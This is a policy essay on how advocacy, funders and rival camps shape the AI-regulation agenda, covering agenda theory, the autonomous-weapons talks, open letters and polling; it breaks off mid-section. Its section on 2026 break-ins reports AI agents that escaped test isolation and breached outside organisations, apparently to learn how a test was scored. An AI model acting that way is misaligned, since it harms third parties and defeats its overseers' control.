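# How advocacy, funding and factional disputes shape the agenda for AI regulation

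## How an issue reaches a government's agenda, and who contests AI's place on it

Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems a government takes up. It comes before drafting, bargaining and voting, and it eliminates far more proposals than any vote does. A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and its committee chairs can follow only a few subjects closely, so artificial intelligence competes for attention with housing, war and taxes. People who agree that governments should regulate AI also compete with one another over which of its harms the rules should address.

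The European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021. In the United States and the United Kingdom, AI regulation moved up the government's agenda mostly after November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, advocates, donors and companies have worked to get AI regulation onto government agendas, to keep it off them, or to settle what kind of problem AI is.

### Two agendas and a ladder

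In *Participation in American Politics* (1972), the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished the public agenda from the formal agenda. The public (or "systemic") agenda holds the issues that people commonly think deserve attention and are a government's proper business. The formal (or "institutional") agenda holds the items that decision-makers have taken up for active and serious consideration. On their account, an issue reaches the public agenda when people widely know about it, share a belief that somebody should act, and agree that a government should be the one to do so. A parent may worry a good deal about chatbots without meeting the last condition, if they think schools or companies should deal with them instead.

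Concern also differs from salience, which is how highly a person ranks an issue relative to others. A voter who tells a pollster that AI alarms her may still choose a candidate based on food prices.

The formal agenda can differ from the public one. In 1976 Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross described several routes onto it. Under "outside initiative", groups with no official position raise public concern until officials respond. Under "mobilisation", officials take up an issue first and then seek public support. Under "inside access", well-placed people take a proposal directly to officials and prefer to keep the wider public out of it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff contrast the effort to prevent AI catastrophes with the climate and animal-welfare movements, describing the AI effort as a project of elites on a technical subject with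 low public salience. That seems much closer to inside access than to outside initiative, at least for the effort's early years.

Five rungs mark how far an issue has climbed.

| Rung | What has happened | Who can hold the issue back |
|---|---|---|
| Press attention | News outlets cover the issue repeatedly, beyond their technology pages | Editors, and whatever else is in the news |
| Hearing | A legislative committee takes evidence on the issue | Committee chairs |
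| Bill | A legislator or a government has put forward a text with operative rules | Whoever controls drafting and the timetable |
| Floor vote | A full chamber votes on the text | Party leaders, who choose what reaches the floor |
| Law in force | The text has become law and its duties bind somebody now | A second chamber, a president or governor with a veto, the courts, later legislatures |

Press attention belongs to the public agenda, and every stage above it belongs to the formal agenda. Some stages are much harder to reach than others. A hearing may take a committee one morning, and a member of the US Congress can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. In recent Congresses, fewer than one bill in twenty has become law. "In force" is a stricter test than "passed", because legislatures often set a start date well ahead and sometimes postpone it. In the United States, a state law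 can also be overridden by a national law or rule, which is called federal preemption.

The ladder fits the American system best. In the United Kingdom, the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, so the important contest often takes place before a bill exists. In the European Union, the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, which the Parliament and the member states' ministers must then both approve. Heads of government can also bypass the ladder. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, both without a vote in Congress.

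### Streams, windows and gatekeepers

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation of why an issue can stall for years and then rise quickly on a government's agenda. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transport policy. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run through a government more or less independently.

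In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something that should be fixed. This can happen when a statistic worsens, when people complain about an existing programme, or after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event such as an accident or an attack. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists circulate, often for years. Proposals survive if specialists judge them workable, affordable and compatible with their own values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and changes of personnel after elections.

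A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money and reputation in an idea and wait for an opportunity to advance it. Windows can open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, or without warning. As a result, the solution often exists before the problem it ends up solving, and advocates who start drafting only after a disaster may find that someone else's text is already under consideration.

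Critics of Kingdon's model object that the streams are less separate than he supposed, since the people who define a problem often have a remedy in mind. The model is also hard to test, because anyone looking back at a law that passed can find a policy window to explain it. It is more useful for diagnosing failure, where it helps identify which stream was missing.

Kingdon's model explains little about how advocacy organisations choose their causes. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asked why international campaigns since the early 1990s have helped to bring about bans on particular weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons have escaped campaigners' notice. Carpenter gave more weight to the decisions of "gatekeepers", the highly connected organisations inside the advocacy network, than to states or "norm entrepreneurs", the people who first press for a new standard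 of conduct. In a blog post about the article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter (2011) wrote that it matters which organisations take up the issue.

E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's later book, *"Lost" Causes*, lists attributes that make gatekeepers more likely to take up an issue, including an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clearly constructed problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal. By those criteria, a man arrested after a false face-recognition match makes an easier cause than a future loss of human control over AI, in which everyone is a victim and the perpetrator is hard to name. Carpenter also argues that relations within the network shape gatekeepers' preferences, because those relations affect how members perceive both an issue and the people who bring it. The same warning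 may therefore fare differently depending on who gives it. In AI policy, a large funder can also act as a gatekeeper, because its decision to fund work on one harm draws organisations to that harm.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The attempt to regulate autonomous weapons systems by treaty is the longest-running for any use of AI, and it shows both the power of a gatekeeper and the limits of that power. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines these weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor processing rather than human input. Opponents call them killer robots.

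In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter recounts the origins of the campaign against autonomous weapons. From 2004, specialists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control raised concern about these weapons, but established advocacy organisations virtually ignored their calls for a ban. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the world's best-known human-rights organisations, published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty organisations attended a conference in London in April 2013, just before the campaign's public launch outside Parliament, and 29 had formally signed up by mid-May.

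The timing is good evidence for Carpenter's thesis. The argument for a ban had been available for eight years when an organisation with more standing took it up in 2012. Public demand doesn't easily explain the result either. World Politics Review notes that the public was barely aware of autonomous weapons, while remotely piloted drones, which resonated far more, attracted no comparable campaign for a ban. But one case is not enough to separate the gatekeeper's influence from other causes. The technology had advanced since 2004, and the prominence of drones may have made a warning about their autonomous successors easier to believe. Carpenter's account also doesn't explain why Human Rights Watch changed its mind when it did.

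The issue then quickly reached a formal agenda. In 2014 governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. They also hold a review conference every five years, much like one of Kingdon's scheduled windows. According to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*, at the December 2021 conference a majority of the 125 members wanted curbs on these weapons for the first time. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the meeting produced only a vague statement about considering possible measures.

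Advocates came to the next conference, in November 2026, better prepared. That September, a group of governmental experts had finished its final report, which contained what diplomats called "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the text did not reflect all the progress delegates had made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Three organisations asked governments to turn those elements into a binding protocol within a year, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call for such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross count quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres,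 the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries at the conference favoured binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

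Delegations then fought over a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the successive drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so this is a participant's account. The majority began the week with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had bracketed its operative parts and proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain, and then, after further concessions, an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three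 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

So the members have agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible; the expert group may still recommend one, Anews reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold goes further, arguing that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Cyprus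 Mail reports that some observers and former military officers similarly want states to consider working outside the present framework, in a process where no single government would have a veto.

On the ladder, autonomous weapons have had press attention and the diplomatic equivalent of many hearings, and the expert group's elements are roughly a draft bill. The CCW has held no floor vote, because it decides by consensus, and no law has come into force there. In Kingdon's terms, two of the streams were in place in November 2026. Governments recognised a problem, with Cyprus Mail noting alarm over the weapons' use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and a proposal was ready. The politics failed, and under a consensus rule a handful of unwilling governments can block agreement. Human Rights Watch's decision in 2012 helped move the issue from obscurity to formal talks in about eighteen months,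 but twelve further years of talks have not produced a binding rule.

### The three camps

Arguments about regulating AI more generally involve three loose camps. Journalists often write of "AI safety" and "AI ethics", or of "long-term" and "near-term" concerns. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain the problems with these labels. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it affects. "Near-term" can belittle concern about discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" is likely inaccurate for dangers that may do serious damage within a decade. Names that describe each camp's priorities are a little less loaded.

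The catastrophic-risk camp is most concerned that AI could cause mass death, a loss of human control or extinction. Its members reason that developers may build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals people intend, and that a mistake on this scale might be impossible to correct. Many also fear that people will use AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. Members of the camp therefore want governments to act before the harm occurs, through independent audits, export controls and other checks on developers of the most capable systems. Some want development to stop until it is safe.

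One of the camp's oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Campos and Schiff recount that he and his colleagues at first wanted to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then turned in 2005 to countering its dangers. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Tegmark, published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. A small number of wealthy donors paid for much of the camp's growth.

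The present-harms camp focuses on damage that AI systems already do, including surveillance, poor conditions for workers, environmental costs, and biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. Its members trace these harms to prejudice and inequality in the societies and companies that build and use the systems, so they doubt that better engineering will be enough. They prioritize the people who already carry the heaviest burdens, and they hold developers responsible for the systems they release. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of the companies behind AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led AI ethics work at Google, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League grew out of Joy Buolamwini's research on errors in commercial face-analysis software.

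By one measure, this camp had early success. Campos and Schiff observe that the overwhelming majority of government strategy documents on AI include large sections on its ethical implications. But these documents are not bills, and their ethics sections do not bind companies.

The light-touch camp consists of companies, investors and officials who want few binding rules on how developers build AI. Its members generally accept that people can misuse AI, but they argue that laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover much of the misuse. They want governments to punish harmful uses instead of licensing or restricting development. They expect compliance costs to fall hardest on small firms and on programmers who publish their models for anyone to use. In the United States they add that fifty different state laws would be unworkable and that strict rules would give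 China an advantage. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Facebook's owner Meta and the internet trade association NetChoice make this case.

Bristow and colleagues attribute the division between the first two camps partly to a disagreement about probability. Catastrophic-risk advocates think that continued progress will eventually allow somebody to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while present-harms advocates think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. The camps also differ in their values, and these disagreements have led to an often bitter quarrel over attention and money. Yet both believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policy proposals. Campos and Schiff find shared concerns about privacy, manipulation, labour displacement and independent auditing, and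 warn that any broad description of the two communities will be wrong about many of their members.

Autonomous weapons concern people on both sides of the supposed divide between AI ethics and catastrophic risk. They were among the worries that drove the AI ethics movement in the first two decades of the century, and human-rights groups run the campaign against them. Tegmark, from the catastrophic-risk camp, joined those groups in condemning the outcome in Geneva. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch had spoken of the weapons' "existential dangers", a phrase more common in Tegmark's camp.

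Companies can also belong to more than one camp. The leaders of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and both companies compete to build it. People disagree about whether doing both is prudent or self-serving, both within the catastrophic-risk camp and outside it.

Many people belong to none of the camps. Parents' groups ask for limits on chatbots that talk to children, and unions bargain over automation. Publishers and musicians want to be paid when developers train models on their work. Some national-security officials care mainly about keeping advanced chips from rival states, and may side with one camp on export controls and another on everything else. Most legislators have no settled position on AI.

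## How warnings of catastrophe attract attention

Legislators with no settled position on AI still follow the news, and so do voters. The catastrophic-risk camp has tried to reach both in much the same way each time. An organisation writes a short text and persuades people with authority to sign it, and reporters cover it because of who signed. Reporters then ask officials for a response, some officials arrange a meeting or a hearing, and press coverage fades within weeks.

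Publicizing warnings of catastrophe works only if news coverage affects what people regard as important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued in 1972 that the news media have limited power over what people think but much more over what they think about. Later researchers doubted that this still holds when audiences can choose outlets that suit them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Swedish evidence from Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck that it does. They found that the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time, but they found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. A warning that gets one day of coverage may therefore change very little. Heavy coverage alone isn't sufficient either. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), an issue becomes political when heavy coverage coincides with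 open disagreement and a public that considers the issue relevant.

### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The press reported it on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it the same day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

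The institute's main demand in the letter was a six-month pause. To support this, it cited harms ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to machine minds that might replace people. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, and it also asked for a new regulator, audits, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm.

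The businessman Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a post on a discussion forum popular with people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, lists the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, CNN and Time among the outlets that covered it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, attributed both the attention and the pushback to the letter's dire tone and famous signatories.

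No leading laboratory paused, as Musk himself had predicted. But in a China Daily (2023) report, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation".

The first official response came quickly. On 17 April, the date given in MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023), twelve members of the European Parliament published their own letter. They included the two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, the general law the Commission had proposed in 2021. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they rejected some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they saw as its core message, that AI needed "significant political attention". (China Daily reported that they asked for political "action".) They promised to add rules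 to the Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which chatbots run, and called for a global summit.

The response of twelve negotiators of the EU's AI Act to the Future of Life Institute's open letter is probably the clearest documented link between a warning and an official act in 2023, but the letter was not the only influence. The negotiators wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's widespread access to it, had made them "pause and reflect" on their work, and they mentioned the letter only after that. The institute had also been lobbying for years to bring general-purpose systems under the Act. The letter probably gave the negotiators an occasion to announce something that ChatGPT had already made them consider.

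On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. He said he had quit to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. As with a signed statement, reporters covered the warning because of who gave it and what he appeared to be giving up.

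Official meetings followed within days, and the order matters for any claim about causes.

| Date in 2023 | Warning | Official act |
|---|---|---|
| 22–29 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter | |
| 17 April | | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the letter |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | |
| 4 May | | US officials meet four technology chief executives at the White House |
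| 16 May | | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 24 May | | The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement | |
| Mid-July | | Vice President Kamala Harris meets consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders |
| 25 July | | The same Senate subcommittee hears Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei |

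Four of these six official acts preceded the May statement, so it cannot have prompted them. The pause letter and Hinton's departure could have, but the official record of the White House meeting offers little support for this. The White House (2023) listed risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values", and mentioned neither the letter nor extinction. It described the meeting as part of existing work, including a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that officials had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Harris (2023) raised similar concerns about security, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. President Biden, who dropped in, came closer to the camp's language when he told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (AP, *Biden, Harris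 meet with CEOs about AI risks*, 2023).

American officials thus took up AI risk in the spring of 2023, but mostly as the present-harms camp described it. Harris's July guests also came from that camp. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) describes a discussion of harm and discrimination, in which she rejected the "false choice" between protecting people and advancing innovation. Sunak was more receptive to the other camp. Downing Street's account of his meeting with the three executives included "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

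### Twenty-two words

The statement of 30 May was the simplest of the three texts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains the whole statement, a single 22-word sentence saying that the world should give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that listing thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message", and that a single sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. The center first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the large laboratories, where employees signed it. Each group's signatures presumably made the next group's easier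 to get. Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

Over 350 people signed, a small fraction of the pause letter's total, but they included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies had mostly stayed away from the pause letter in March. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that neither Musk, Wozniak nor anyone from Meta had signed, while some people from outside technology had, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben had reason to worry that AI would compete with climate change for attention. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems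 in time.

Officials reacted within days. Sunak shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary told reporters who asked about it that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. On 1 June Biden told graduating air force cadets that some scientists worried AI could overtake human thinking. Such remarks commit a government to very little. The Senate hearing of 25 July is stronger evidence that the statement, or at least its signatories' standing, had an effect, because all three witnesses had signed it.

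In Kingdon's terms, the center's brief statement added to the problem stream but not to the policy stream, and others already had policies to propose. At the hearing of 16 May, two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman had asked senators for regulation and supported a licence requirement for the makers of the most capable models. A week before the statement appeared, he and two colleagues had also proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A legislator who was alarmed by the statement and wanted to act would have found a leading AI company's proposals readily available. Some observers were suspicious for this reason; the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the whole exercise was a marketing ploy.

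### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, this time with a short text that also contained a demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. (The institute's website dates the statement 22 September; it became public a month later.)

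The signatories were far more varied than in 2023. Bengio signed, as did Hinton and several other Nobel laureates. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. Susan Rice, who had attended the White House meeting of May 2023 as Biden's domestic policy adviser, signed as a private citizen. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures, about four times the pause letter's total.

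The press covered it widely, and headlines often began with Harry and Meghan or with Bannon's unlikely agreement with them. An official response is much harder to find. No government adopted the prohibition, and nothing like the meetings of May 2023 followed. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute, but on a present harm to identifiable people rather than on superintelligence. The work was to include training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.

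The statement with the most signatures got the least response from officials. One reason may be that it called for a prohibition, which would mean confronting the companies, whereas an official can agree that extinction matters without committing to anything. The lack of chief executives among the signatories may also have mattered, because a government that cannot judge a technical claim for itself will probably give weight to an admission by the people building the technology. The change of administration is at least as plausible a cause, since Trump's officials mostly favored light-touch regulation. These explanations are difficult to separate with one case.

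### Downs's issue-attention cycle

A simpler possibility is that the novelty had worn off. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that American attention to domestic problems follows what he called the issue-attention cycle, in which a problem suddenly "leaps into prominence", stays there briefly and then fades while still largely unresolved.

Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists and may alarm specialists, but the public ignores it. Then comes "alarmed discovery", often after a dramatic event, when people are alarmed by the problem and eager to solve it quickly. Next they realise what significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage in which it gets only occasional notice. He thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people do not suffer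 from it directly, if the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it does not stay exciting for long. The first two conditions fit the fear of an AI catastrophe well, since such a catastrophe has no victims yet and many people and companies profit from rapid progress in AI.

Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood later tested his idea on the US federal government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy, Downs's own example, was the most concentrated, with two-thirds of its activity in the 1970s. Activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern.

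Peters and Hogwood also found that, in the five areas they singled out, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because their data for the 1930s begin in 1933 while those for the 1970s run into 1982. But the explanation is persuasive. An alarmed government sets up agencies, and their staff, budgets and clients remain after the alarm has passed. Later, a new organisation usually replaces the old one and takes over similar work, which Peters and Hogwood called "succession".

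The pause letter fits Downs's description closely. The demand for a six-month halt was front-page news in late March 2023 but had little place in official discussion by the summer. Costs also entered the debate, as officials in Washington and London talked more about growth and competition with China. Much as Peters and Hogwood would predict, the British and American governments both kept offices that test advanced models, though they dropped the word "safety" from the names. The UK set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the summit it hosted, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

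Downs's model fits AI as a whole less well. Several studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found sharp increases in coverage over a number of years, and new products have kept the subject in the news since. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, other researchers have found that coverage of chatbots and similar tools spikes around the time of major technical advances and policy debates. That pattern suggests short cycles on top of a rising trend. Testing this properly would take several years of counts that separate stories about catastrophe from stories about AI in general. Downs's critics also object that he neglected how one issue can sustain attention to another, as arguably happens when a story about chatbots and children brings up the broader dangers of AI.

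### Who led the debate in Sweden

The American and British cases show famous researchers getting attention, but people remember these cases because they succeeded. Bruinsma and colleagues looked more systematically at one country, searching the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers for pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI. After removing duplicates, they had 318 articles, 74 of which mentioned AI more than in passing.

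An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist from the team divided up the articles and read them with the authors' names removed. They classified an article as being about short-term risk if its core argument was about a concrete, current problem, and about long-term risk if it was about hypothetical or existential dangers. Of the 74 articles, 31 were about short-term risk, 11 were about long-term risk, and 32 made no argument about risk.

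Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, and company and university authors wrote the other four together. Academics without company co-authors wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none, and most of the politicians' articles did not argue about risk. The team tentatively concluded that an academic elite was leading the debate while politicians were relatively quiet. This would be a change for Sweden, where earlier research on computers and robots had found that voters followed the parties.

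The numbers are small, and the breakdown by authors' occupation is inconsistent, with 14 articles by politicians in one place and 12 in another. Apparently only one person read each article for the study, so the paper can't show how often two readers would have agreed. Opinion pages also favour professors, who have the time and standing to write for them, and without a comparison with other technical subjects it's hard to know whether AI is unusual. Politicians who write few opinion pieces may be busy elsewhere, and much of the lawmaking on AI for Sweden was happening in Brussels.

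The details are less encouraging for the catastrophic-risk camp than the headline finding. Computer scientists wrote none of the long-term-risk articles, and a single mathematician wrote four of the 11. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, two months before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and the rise was steepest for short-term risk. In February, before the letter appeared, an article in Göteborgs-Posten accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the newspaper published a reply whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A member of Bruinsma's team had co-written the reply, and a colleague classified it. Alarm about AI in general may have drawn readers' attention, but most of the opinion writers who used that attention wrote about dangers other than long-term risk.

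### The break-ins of 2026

The warnings of 2023 and 2025 concerned things that had not happened. In 2026 companies' own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another while OpenAI tested their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026, and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says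 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect policy, defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that worse may follow, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The break-ins meet most of this definition, but it is doubtful that they meet the last condition, because the companies often knew about them first. Some of Anthropic's tests dated back to April, so the company could prepare its account before anybody asked for one.

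Several official inquiries and meetings followed:

- In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.
- On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported.
- On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.
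- On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk, with witnesses from the laboratories and people who had recently left them, according to the broadcaster KSAT.

Only Hawley's investigation is clearly a response to a break-in. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the inquiry, though it may have made it more urgent. Officials in the Security Council and in New York were listening to the same kinds of people who had signed the earlier texts. Warnings also continued alongside the incidents. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July, and in September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for industry coordination on the pace of development.

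Officials in 2026 therefore seem to have responded to the events and the warnings together, as they probably did in 2023, when the event was the arrival of ChatGPT. Years of warnings had made "loss of control" a familiar idea, so an official could see a botched security test as an early case of it and knew which experts to call. The break-ins had an identifiable victim and a company to hold responsible, which Carpenter's gatekeepers look for and a warning about the future lacks. Senators can investigate a break-in, while in 2023 they could only ask witnesses about their fears.

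Even so, the first national response in the United States was not binding. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

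## Which warnings move voters and legislators

An official who expects voters to forget about AI before the next election can safely respond to a warning with only a hearing or a voluntary accord. Most polls are a poor guide to whether voters will forget, because pollsters mostly ask about concern, which voters can express without effort, and less often about salience, or how important AI is to them compared with other issues. Neither measure shows whether voters are willing to act on AI by signing a petition, donating, phoning a representative or changing their vote.

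Public concern about AI was already high at the start of 2026. In *AI Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 65 per cent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Even among the few who felt very positive about AI's effects, 43 per cent wanted more regulation. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 40 per cent of registered voters called AI regulation extremely urgent and 37 per cent called it very urgent. A press release, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (EIN Presswire, 2026), cites a December 2025 YouGov poll in which 77 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity.

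Questions about salience make people choose among issues. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), about 1,000 registered voters picked the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on. Of the 21 issues, the top one appeared on 57 per cent of lists, and six appeared on 8 per cent or fewer. Someone worried about AI could easily leave it off such a list because five other issues worried them more.

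### A test of eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which harms advocates should talk about if they want AI to rank higher as an issue. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI's risks; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They share the catastrophic-risk camp's aims but doubt that talking about extinction will achieve them.

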